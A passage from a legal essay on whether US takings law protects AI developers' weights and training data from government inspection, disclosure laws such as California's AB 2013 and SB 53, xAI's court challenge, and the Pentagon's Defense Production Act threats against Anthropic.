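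Inspectors may not need to enter a building, because they could log in from a government office or demand that the developer send them a file. Roberts wrote about invasions "by plane, boat, cable, or beachcomber", and an electronic copy does not fit easily on that list. A developer would reply that the right to exclude matters even more for secrets than for land, as Blackmun recognised in *Monsanto*. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes this argument against California's training-data law. The company contends that a state which forces it to publish facts about its datasets has appropriated its right to exclude competitors from them, so a court need not apply a balancing test.

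That is an advocate's argument, and it is stronger against publication than against confidential inspection, which still keeps competitors out. *Monsanto* is also an obstacle, because the Court decided that case on the owner's expectations. Roberts cited it in *Cedar Point* without suggesting that the Court had used the wrong test.

A government can more easily defend a rule requiring access to a finished product than one requiring access to the weights. California's lawyers had relied on an earlier decision that let people hand out leaflets at the PruneYard shopping centre. Roberts distinguished that case because the PruneYard welcomed about 25,000 customers a day, whereas the farms were closed to the public. A rule that stopped a developer from banning safety researchers who test its public chatbot would be closer to the PruneYard case, since the developer has already opened the chatbot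 to the public. The weights of a closed model are more like the farms because the developer keeps them private.

Even a developer that proved a per se taking might recover little. If inspectors looked at the weights for two days, disclosed nothing and left without a copy, the developer would lose some staff time and perhaps a few hours of computing. The developer could ask for something like a licence fee if the government kept a copy and ran it for a year.

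### Bump stocks and magazines

The expansion of per se rules did little for owners whose goods became illegal. The main cases concern gun accessories. Bump stocks use a rifle's recoil to make it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. A gunman used rifles fitted with them to kill dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, and the next year Maryland banned possession of bump stocks and similar devices without offering compensation. An exception for existing owners required approval from the federal firearms agency, which would not process their applications.

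In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, held that the law was not a per se taking. The majority distinguished *Horne* because the government had acquired the raisins in that case, while Maryland did not require owners to hand their devices to the state or anyone else. It read Scalia's warning in *Lucas* to mean that the total-wipeout rule did not help owners of goods. Judge Julius Richardson dissented on this point, reasoning that forcing people to give up possession deprives them of their property just as a seizure does.

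The majority did not fully answer Richardson's point that the Supreme Court, in the eagle-feather case, had relied on dealers being able to keep their stock, whereas Maryland's owners could not keep theirs. His reasoning would help a developer ordered to delete a model more than one ordered only to stop selling it. Under the majority's reasoning, both developers would lose if the government did not use the model itself.

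The federal government banned bump stocks soon afterwards by reinterpreting an old statute. Congress had prohibited new machine guns for private owners in 1986, and for years the firearms agency had told manufacturers that most bump stocks were not machine guns. In December 2018 it decided that they were, and gave owners about three months to destroy them or hand them in. The Federal Circuit rejected a claim for compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). It held that owners had bought their bump stocks subject to the 1986 prohibition and to the agency's authority to interpret it. They had never had a secure right to keep a device that the agency might validly classify as a machine gun, so the rule took no property from them. The court did not rely on a general power to ban dangerous goods.

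This extended the background-law exception in *Lucas* to a modern federal statute and an agency's reading of it. Scalia had described the exception mainly in terms of old rules of property and nuisance. For AI, the closest parallel would be a statute already in force when a company trained its model, such as one that let officials restrict exports of dangerous technology. The government would argue that the company's property was already subject to that restriction when it invested. This argument is persuasive if the statute plainly covered such models, and less so if officials first thought of applying it to them after training.

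In June 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Garland v. Cargill*, by six votes to three, that bump stocks are not machine guns and that the agency had exceeded its authority. This removed the premise of *McCutchen*, because the prohibition that supposedly limited the owners' title had never applied to their property. *Cargill* did not overrule *McCutchen*, because the justices were interpreting the firearms statute and had no takings claim before them. A court can still accept that a valid statute limits what an owner acquires, but it should now check first whether the statute covers the goods.

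Owners face a further problem when a rule is unlawful, because the government has often argued that it owes compensation only for acts it had authority to perform. The Federal Circuit weakened that defence in August 2024, in *Darby Development Co. v. United States*. The court allowed landlords to seek compensation for the federal eviction ban during the Covid-19 pandemic, even though the health agency that imposed it had exceeded its powers. The majority treated the ban as the government's own act because officials had issued it as part of their normal duties. An AI developer harmed by an invalid order may therefore have a claim for past losses, at least in that court, as well as a right to have the order set aside.

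In 2016, California voters banned possession of gun magazines holding more than ten rounds, including those bought lawfully. Owners could sell them to a licensed dealer, move them out of the state, permanently alter them to hold fewer rounds or surrender them to the police for destruction. In *Duncan v. Bonta* (2021), an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a facial takings challenge to the ban. The majority reasoned that the state acquired nothing for its own use, and that an owner who could sell or modify a magazine still had something of value. It left open whether an individual owner could prove a larger loss.

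*Duncan* is weak authority today because the Supreme Court vacated the judgment in June 2022 and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case under a new test for gun laws. The justices did not criticise the takings analysis, but a vacated judgment does not bind later courts. The Ninth Circuit applied the new test in March 2025 and upheld the magazine ban again. Lawyers can still cite the 2021 reasoning as persuasive authority, and it would help a government that let a developer sell its model abroad or release a version with the dangerous capabilities removed.

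### When a state redefines property

*McCutchen* shows how a government can win by arguing that the owner's rights were always limited. The Takings Clause would protect very little if a legislature could make that true just by declaring it. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023). Geraldine Tyler owed about $15,000 in property taxes, interest and penalties on a flat in Minneapolis. The county seized the flat, sold it for $40,000 and kept the remaining $25,000. Minnesota law gave her no right to the surplus.

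The justices ruled unanimously for Tyler. Roberts wrote that state law is an important source of property rights but cannot be the only one, since a state could otherwise avoid paying by ceasing to recognize a traditional right just before taking the property. He traced an owner's claim to the surplus back to Magna Carta. He also noted that Minnesota protected the same interest in other situations. For example, a bank that sells a house to recover a mortgage debt must give the owner whatever is left over. The state therefore could not make an exception just for cases where it would keep the surplus itself.

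The same reasoning would apply if a state generally protected trade secrets but declared that AI training methods were not property when it wanted to publish them. Torruella had made a similar argument about Massachusetts and tobacco companies' recipes, and *Tyler* gives his view stronger legal support. xAI cites *Tyler* on this point against California.

*Tyler* does not stop states from changing their law, however. A state that narrowed trade secret protection for every industry, and only for information created in the future, would treat AI developers like everyone else. Roberts also relied on centuries of practice in tax sales. American courts have protected secret recipes and processes since the nineteenth century, but no such tradition exists for a file of several hundred billion numbers. A developer would have to persuade a judge that the file is a new kind of secret process.

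### TikTok and the chance to sell

The case closest to AI concerned a recommendation algorithm. In April 2024 Congress passed a law against apps controlled by foreign adversaries, which named TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance. The law required app stores and hosting companies to stop supporting TikTok in the United States from January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance first sold it in a way that ended Chinese control. TikTok claimed that no such sale was feasible and that the law would therefore force it to shut down (Congressional Research Service, 2024). It relied mainly on free speech but also argued that the law was a taking.

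TikTok had offered the government a less drastic arrangement, in which the American company Oracle would store its data and review its source code, and officials could temporarily shut the platform down if TikTok broke certain terms. The government doubted that Oracle could adequately review so much code, and thought that China could influence the app through commercial features that no code review would reveal. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington, called this a dispute about judgment rather than fact and deferred to the government. Courts would probably defer in the same way if an AI developer offered inspection as an alternative to a ban on national security grounds.

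TikTok based its takings claim only on the total-wipeout rule, not on *Penn Central* balancing. The judges rejected the claim in a few paragraphs, which inversecondemnation reprints in full. They held that Congress had left TikTok with choices short of total loss, because ByteDance could sell the American business or spin off the global one. TikTok had argued that a sale was impractical, largely because China restricted the export of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. The judges blamed China for that obstacle and wrote that accepting the argument would let a foreign adversary make an American security law unconstitutional by blocking the sale.

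They added that TikTok would not have lost everything even without the algorithm, since it could still sell its other code, brand and large user base. This second reason is sounder for other cases because it depends only on what the company still owned, whereas the first depends on an unusual dispute about who had prevented the sale.

Writing on inversecondemnation, a lawyer who represents property owners accepted the reasoning but disliked the idea that an owner must give up ownership to avoid a taking. He thought a *Penn Central* claim would have depended heavily on the character of the government's action. That seems right, and national security would have weighed against TikTok. But a judge would also have had to consider how much a forced sale with a deadline lowers the price, a question the total-wipeout rule made irrelevant.

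The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, but it considered only free speech, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling remains the only appellate decision on the takings claim. A year later ByteDance transferred control of the American app to a joint venture in which it kept a stake of just under 20 per cent. This supports the judges' view that a sale was possible, although it followed negotiations between the American and Chinese governments and repeated delays in enforcement. If a developer faced a release ban that it could not escape by selling, it would have a better argument than TikTok that the government had caused its loss, but it would still have to prove that its remaining code, customers and brand were worth nothing.

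## 2023 to 2026: laws that make AI developers disclose

Congress forced a sale of TikTok, but American governments at first mostly required AI developers to disclose information. Between 2023 and 2026 the federal government, California and New York adopted disclosure rules that differ in who receives the information and whether a developer may withhold its trade secrets. A developer has almost no takings claim against a rule that sends its secrets to officials in confidence or lets the developer redact them. California's law on training data does neither, and xAI has challenged it in court.

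### Reports to federal officials

In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies training very powerful models. The order set the initial threshold at 10^26 computing operations, more than developers were thought to have used for any model then on the market. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to describe their training plans and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. They also had to say who held the model's weights and how they guarded them against theft, but they did not have to hand over the weights.

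Biden relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, the part of the 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Title VII also bars officials from publishing information that a company asks to keep confidential, unless the President finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule can go to prison for up to a year.

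This is an express promise of the kind that Monsanto had for only six years, so a developer could reasonably have relied on it. If an official had published a developer's training plans to help a rival, the developer would have had a strong claim. But the promise has an exception, so if the President had released the plans after making the finding about national defence, the government could have answered that the developer knew about the exception when it filed its report.

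No court had to decide the point. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

### Public documents, with and without redactions

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires AI developers to disclose some information to the public and some only to the state. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the larger ones must send it summaries of the risks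 of using their models internally. The reports sent to the office are exempt from the state's public records law.

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. A developer would struggle to show that the disclosure requirement takes its property, because it decides first what to withhold. It might have a claim if the state rejected an honest redaction and forced disclosure of the secret.

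New York reached a similar compromise in the RAISE Act. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed developers to redact trade secrets from the safety protocols they published, but let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a much fuller version on request. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53.

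California's earlier statute on training data, AB 2013, contains no right to redact. Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians must post a summary of their training datasets that covers twelve topics. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, these include who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected them and how it modified them. Developers do not have to publish weights, architecture or the full contents of a dataset. The law exempts systems used only for security, operating aircraft or national defence.

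The statute requires a "high-level" summary, which gives developers some room to stay general. But it has no procedure for claiming that one of the twelve answers is a trade secret. A developer may redact a detail of its training from the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, then have to decide how much of that detail to include in its data summary.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials deeper access than any of these American laws. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and, if those are not enough, get access to the model to evaluate it, through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. Officials must protect the trade secrets they see. The EU's counterpart to the Takings Clause, Article 17 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights, requires fair compensation when someone is deprived of possessions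 but allows laws that regulate the use of property in the general interest. The European Court of Justice has applied Article 17 much as Blackmun applied the Takings Clause in *Monsanto*. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a broadcaster with exclusive rights to football matches objected to a rule that let rivals show short extracts while paying only the cost of access to the signal. The court found no breach of the right to property, because Sky had bought its rights after the EU adopted the rule.

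### Drug prices in Oregon

The most important precedent for an AI developer in California concerns drug prices. In 2018 Oregon passed a law requiring manufacturers to report on any drug that cost at least $100 a month and whose price had risen by 10 per cent or more over the previous year. They had to explain the increase and supply figures for costs, sales and profits. A state agency posts this information on its website but must leave out trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020 manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports. The agency has not published any of the information they claimed was secret.

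The industry's trade association, PhRMA, argued that every use of the public-interest exception would be a taking. Judge Michael Mosman agreed in 2024, finding that all three *Penn Central* factors favoured the companies, but the Ninth Circuit reversed him in August 2025 in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. Judge Lucy Koh wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Jennifer Sung joined. Judge Carlos Bea disagreed with them about free speech but agreed that the takings claim failed, although he accepted only part of their reasoning on takings.

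Oregon had argued that the suit was premature because the agency had not published any secrets. Koh disagreed because a single finding about the public interest would require the agency to publish, and because Oregon's lawyer had acknowledged that the lawsuit might have influenced the agency's restraint. A developer may therefore be able to sue before a regulator publishes anything.

PhRMA first argued under the total-wipeout rule that a published secret is worth nothing. Koh answered that the Supreme Court had used the *Penn Central* factors in *Monsanto*, that *Lucas* concerned land, and that publication would not always destroy a secret's whole value. PhRMA did not claim a physical taking, so the judges did not have to decide whether the rule protecting the strawberry growers' right to exclude also covers secrets. But Koh quoted an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that "no one conceives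 of such requirements as physical takings".

She then considered the three factors, starting with the companies' expectations. Congress had regulated drug labels since 1906, and several states had recently passed price transparency laws, so manufacturers should have expected further regulation. Oregon's trade secret statute had allowed disclosure in the public interest since 1987. The manufacturers also submitted their data under a law that expressly authorised publication, as Monsanto had done after 1978. Koh added that expectations would vary with the type of secret and would be especially weak for drug safety information.

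Mosman had distinguished *Monsanto* because Oregon gave the companies nothing in return for their secrets. Koh replied that the companies received the ability to sell a highly regulated product, and that a company could stop selling drugs in Oregon if it valued its secrets more than those sales. PhRMA called that choice illusory. Koh conceded that the argument had some support in *Horne*, where the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a government benefit. But she thought the drug market was more like the pesticide market, and that publishing data was unlike seizing a crop.

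This is the weakest part of her opinion. Roberts had tied *Monsanto* to information about hazards, and although drugs can be hazardous, Oregon was asking about prices and profits. Oregon was also claiming to grant a permission that came largely from the federal Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs for sale. Torruella had rejected a similar argument in the tobacco case.

On economic impact, Koh accepted that publishing a secret can make it worthless. But Oregon's definition of a trade secret also covers compilations, whose value may lie in the combination of facts. If the agency published two figures from a confidential analysis of fifty, the rest might keep most of its value. Because PhRMA had brought a facial challenge, the possibility of a harmless partial disclosure was enough to defeat it.

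The character of the government's action did not help PhRMA either. Koh treated the law as an ordinary economic programme that spreads benefits and burdens, and noted that the agency could publish a secret only after deciding that the public interest required it. In some cases that interest would clearly outweigh the company's. She left individual manufacturers free to argue that it did not outweigh theirs in a particular disclosure.

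Bea agreed in a footnote that the facial challenge failed. He reasoned that Oregon's long-standing public-interest exception made it unreasonable to expect absolute secrecy, and that PhRMA had chosen to attack every possible disclosure at once. He did not endorse the idea that access to a regulated market compensates a company for its secrets. His reasoning would help a state whose trade secret law has long contained such an exception, but much less so a state that added one just before asking developers for their training methods.

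### The petition to the Supreme Court

In February 2026, PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026) reported PhRMA's complaint that the Ninth Circuit had treated choosing to work in a heavily regulated industry as giving up any expectation of secrecy. The petition's first question concerns free speech. The second, as worded in SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day* (2026), is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries "categorically lack" protected expectations in their trade secrets.

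The U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026) shows that Oregon at first declined to respond. On March 26, xAI filed a brief as an outside party, through a lawyer who also represents it against California. Four days later, the Court asked Oregon for a response. Oregon filed its opposition on May 28, according to a letter to the Court from PhRMA's lawyer, Kedem (2026).

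On June 22 the justices asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before them, whether they should take the case. *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) reports that they ask this in only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions they receive each term. The request therefore suggests serious interest, but it does not mean they have agreed to hear the case.

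In *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, Scherer (2026) described the dispute as being about how far states can compel disclosure across regulated sectors. The answer matters to xAI. If heavy regulation alone defeats an owner's expectations, each new AI statute makes the next one easier to defend, because it adds to the regulation that developers should have foreseen.

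The petition overstates how broad the Ninth Circuit's ruling was. Koh treated regulation as one reason among several and said that expectations depend on the particular secret. The justices could reject any categorical rule and still rule for Oregon on Bea's narrower ground. They would also have no actual publication to examine. A ruling on the exchange theory would be more useful to AI developers, because without one, a state could call access to almost any market a benefit and ask for secrets in return.

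### xAI's claim against California

xAI began developing models in the spring of 2023 and gave some members of the public access to the first, Grok-1, that November. AB 2013 was then still two months from its introduction in the legislature. The statute reaches back to systems released since the start of 2022, so it covers every version of Grok.

xAI says it has trade secrets in the sources of its data, the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. A rival that learned of an unusual source could acquire the same data. xAI requires employees to sign confidentiality terms and lets them open only the datasets they need, and only while a project lasts. As a precaution, it posted what it called a "high-level, limited disclosure" in December 2025. The company says this revealed no secrets but fears that California will demand more.

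xAI's takings claim is an as-applied challenge, so xAI does not have to show that AB 2013 takes property from every developer. To argue that the law causes a per se taking, xAI compared itself to the suppliers in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), who held liens on unfinished Navy boats as security for unpaid bills and lost them when the government took the boats. The Supreme Court required compensation because the suppliers had property before the government acted and none afterwards. xAI argued that publication would likewise leave it with no property in its secrets.

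The comparison with *Armstrong* helps xAI on the size of its loss, but not on what the government gained. The government in *Armstrong* kept the boats free of the suppliers' claims, while California would not acquire xAI's data or use it to build anything. After *Stolfi*, a lower court in the Ninth Circuit is unlikely to accept that publishing trade secrets is a per se taking, although PhRMA did not make the argument in the form that xAI does.

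xAI has a better argument under *Penn Central*, because its circumstances differ from those of drug companies. It invested in data in 2023, when state and federal law protected trade secrets and AI had no history of regulation comparable to a century of drug laws. California could hardly describe disclosure as the agreed price of releasing Grok-1, since xAI had already released it. At most the state could call disclosure the price of keeping the model on the market.

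That argument becomes weaker with each new model. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 in July 2025, after Newsom signed AB 2013. It could still claim that it gathered some of the data before then, but it knew about the disclosure requirement when it decided to release those models in California. The First Circuit relied on similar timing when it upheld Maine's law on pharmacy benefit managers. To bring the strongest claim, xAI would have to identify a secret it developed before 2024 that still gives it an advantage.

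On economic impact, xAI overstated its support in *Stolfi* by quoting Koh in its motion as if she had written that disclosure extinguishes a secret's value entirely. She wrote only that it "may" do so where the secret is a single piece of data. A mixture of many datasets is closer to the compilations that she thought might survive partial disclosure. If a developer disclosed in a summary only that it used licensed books, public websites and computer code, a rival would not learn which books it had chosen or how much weight it had given them.

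xAI has a stronger argument on the character of the government's action. Oregon's agency must find that the public interest requires disclosure before it publishes a secret, whereas AB 2013 requires every covered developer to post its summary without any such finding. The company also contends that consumers cannot judge a model from the sources or size of its datasets, so the law benefits only competitors and serves no public purpose. It would rather tell customers how its models perform in tests, as it already does in its model cards.

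Artists also have an interest in training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings could use a summary to find a dataset worth checking, although the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. If she then sued for copyright infringement and won, the damages would not count as a loss of xAI's trade secret, just as Monsanto could not have counted sales lost because the public learned of a pesticide's side effects. In 1984, Blackmun rejected a similar objection that a law helping competitors did not serve a public use.

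xAI further complained that AB 2013 was unconstitutionally vague, because a developer could not tell whether its summary should be 100 words long or 100 pages. This argument sits awkwardly with the takings claim. If 100 words would satisfy the law, xAI may not have to reveal any secret at all.

The company also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about its models and by exempting purposes that California favours. The judge who heard its request for an injunction found that it had not shown it was likely to win on that claim either.

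### The injunction and the appeal

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to Mondaq, he accepted that datasets could in principle contain trade secrets but called xAI's account of its own "generalized" and "abstract". xAI had relied on hypotheticals about the industry and had not explained how its data differed from its competitors'. One example in its motion was a legal AI system trained on court decisions from less obvious websites, which gave little information about what xAI itself had done.

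Bernal's ruling was a limited win for California. He decided that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed, but he did not decide that the statute was valid, and he left the company free to bring better evidence. A spokesperson for the state's justice department called the ruling a "key win", according to CNA's *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law*.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without going to court. Mondaq infers that xAI now has to explain why its situation is different. The two companies' summaries are good evidence that a developer can respond to the law without revealing commercially valuable secrets. They do not prove that xAI has no secret data source, because the companies may have used different data. California has also not said whether it considers the summaries sufficient.

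xAI must identify its secrets to prove that it has them, but it need not reveal them to the public in doing so. Courts regularly receive confidential evidence under seal, and xAI's own motion cited an order protecting OpenAI's training data in a copyright case. It could show a judge a particular dataset, explain why rivals do not have it and estimate what disclosure would cost. PhRMA lost by attacking every possible disclosure in Oregon. xAI avoided that mistake by limiting its claim to itself, but then supplied arguments that almost any developer could have made.

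xAI appealed and told the Ninth Circuit that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", as reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The judges heard the appeal on November 18 and seemed sceptical of xAI's case. They pointed to recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI noted.

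The appeal may settle little about takings. California's phrase about an important interest comes from free-speech law, and opponents of the state's climate disclosure rules have also relied mainly on free speech. Even if the judges discuss takings, they could affirm solely because xAI described its secrets too vaguely. A decision that *Stolfi* defeats xAI's expectations would matter much more, because it would extend a ruling about a century-old regulated industry to an industry that had almost no industry-specific rules when xAI entered it.

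### What a deployment licence could require

Suppose Congress requires a licence to deploy powerful models and considers three conditions for granting it: publishing a summary of the training data, giving a regulator confidential access to the weights, and publishing the weights. A court would test each condition under either *Monsanto*'s rational-link standard or the stricter proportionality test from the building-permit cases.

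Congress could almost certainly require a general summary of training data. A developer might train a medical model on published research and on 3 million annotated scans licensed from a hospital group. If the developer must disclose only that the data include licensed medical images, a rival learns very little. If it must name the hospital group, the rival can ask for the same scans, and the developer may lose its head start. An exclusive contract would reduce that risk, because the hospital group could not license the scans to anyone else.

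A licence could probably require the hospital's name too if Congress had a good reason, such as letting patients check whether they had consented to this use of their scans. The requirement would be easier to defend if it applied only to data acquired after the law passed. For older data, a developer could argue, as xAI does, that it had invested before anyone warned it. Requiring the developer to give the name only to the regulator would avoid most of the problem.

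Confidential access to the weights would probably harm the developer less, although it sounds more intrusive. A licence could let officials test the model on the developer's own computers, much as it could let inspectors visit, as long as the officials did not use the model for unrelated government work.

A requirement to deliver a complete copy of the model would need more justification. A court applying the proportionality test would ask why tests on the developer's machines were not enough. Officials might answer that they needed to examine the model's internal workings without the developer watching, or to be sure that the version they tested was the one on sale. They would have less reason to keep the copy after the tests.

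The government's copy would also give thieves another target. If a foreign competitor stole it, the developer might not be able to recover its loss as a taking, because courts generally treat accidental harm by officials as a tort unless the harm was the intended or predictable result of the government's action. The developer would have a clearer claim if Congress had promised confidentiality and an agency later deliberately published the file.

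Publishing the weights would be the hardest condition to impose without payment, because anyone could then run the model and the trade secret in the weights would be gone. Koh's point about partial disclosure would not help the government, since publishing the complete weights would leave no part of them secret. The developer might still make money by hosting the model or helping customers use it, and it would keep its training methods, so its loss would be smaller than the value of the whole business, though it could still be very large. If Congress ordered publication of a closed model already on sale, the developer would have a strong claim under either *Penn Central* or a per se rule.

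The government would argue that a developer accepted the condition by applying for a licence while knowing about it. *Monsanto* and *Stolfi* support that argument, but both concerned information about a product. The weights are most of the product itself, which makes the condition look more like the demand for the Hornes' raisins.

The condition would also have to be connected to the reason for licensing. If Congress licenses powerful models because criminals might misuse them, publishing the weights would make the problem worse, because people could remove the safeguards and nobody could recall the copies. Such a condition would probably fail the proportionality test, and a court might not even find a rational link. Congress would have a better case if the purpose were to let independent researchers study models or to stop a few companies from dominating the market, but it would have to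 explain why supervised access or a paid licence for competitors would not work. It would run less legal risk by paying for the training and making publication of the weights a term of the contract.

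## 2025 and 2026: demands to hand over models or company shares

Disclosure laws require developers to provide information about their models. In February 2026 the Pentagon went further and threatened to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Senators have proposed requiring developers to give officials their model weights, and having the government take half the stock of the major AI companies. A court would have to decide separately for each demand whether any law authorises it, whether it takes property, and how much the government owes.

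### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's later court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

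In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" wording within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to agree. Hegseth warned that if Anthropic refused, he would invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had reportedly accepted them for classified work too.

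Amodei still refused. In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement statutes instead of issuing a DPA order. It began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. The designation was almost the opposite of what Hegseth had threatened. Rozenshtein observes that it is hard to call a company a supply chain risk while claiming that the government cannot do without its technology.

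Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California held that one violated the company's freedom of speech. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

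In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a weak basis for a prediction.

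Anthropic's petition relies on the procurement statute, due process and free speech, and makes no takings claim. Such a claim would have been weak, because the Pentagon took nothing from the company and nobody has a property right in a customer's future orders. The dispute therefore did not settle how far the Defense Production Act reaches or what the government would owe if it used the Act.

### What Title I of the DPA permits

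Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the DPA, which lets the President compel companies to act, rather than Title VII, which President Biden used for his reporting order. Title I gives the President a power over priorities and a broader power over allocation.

Under the priorities power, the President can require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders. If Anthropic were short of computing capacity, it would have to serve the Pentagon before an insurance company. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software. But it would not have settled this dispute, because Anthropic was already willing to sell to the Pentagon and disagreed only about the terms.

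The allocation power lets the President distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. He can also require a company to accept a contract it is capable of performing. During the Korean War, the government used these powers to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian buyers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whose work Rozenshtein discusses, found that the government had barely used allocation since that war. Courts have therefore had few opportunities to define its limits.

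The Pentagon's most likely demand was for the same model without the two contractual restrictions. The government would argue that this is an existing product on different terms, since the weights and capabilities would not change. Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers no version without them. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier can normally reject a priority order from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, but the department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power gives the government a slight advantage.

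That advantage may be smaller than it looks. The words about conditions describe how the President may allocate something, and allocation normally means deciding who gets a scarce product. Removing a ban on surveillance doesn't involve that kind of decision. A judge could read the power as covering delivery dates and quantities but not what a customer may use a service for.

The government would have more trouble ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some agencies have claimed that the DPA lets them order products a company does not normally make. Baker replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant that. The government could answer that the DPA's definition of services covers the development of critical technology. But courts have recently been reluctant to find broad powers in ambiguous statutes. The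 Supreme Court, for example, struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, finding that the FBI wanted a power Congress had chosen not to grant. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, because the DPA expressly authorises compulsion, whereas the FBI had relied on a general statute about court orders. But forced retraining might violate the First Amendment if a court considers a developer's training decisions a form of expression.

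If the government demanded the weights themselves, it could argue that it was buying a copy of a component, because the Act defines materials broadly enough to include components, products and related technical information. A developer that sells only online access would reply that it does not supply the weights to anyone. It could also point out that the original Act gave the President a separate power to seize property, which Congress would not have needed if Title I already let him take whatever he was willing to pay for.

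### Seizure powers that lapsed and those that remain

Title II of the 1950 Act contained that separate power. The President could requisition equipment, supplies and materials if the need was immediate and he had exhausted other ways of getting them on fair terms. He had to pay the owner just compensation. Congress let Title II lapse in 1953.

The surviving parts of the DPA also need regular renewal. Most of the Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A later extension ran to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would move the date to December 11, 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) shows the House took up a spending bill containing a division with that title on September 1. President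 Trump signed the bill the next day, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

The renewal almost certainly took effect, since the law firm Akin was still describing new uses of the Act in late October, in Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), on oil production. In April a House committee approved a longer-term bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026), so the powers a developer faces next year may differ from those Hegseth threatened to use.

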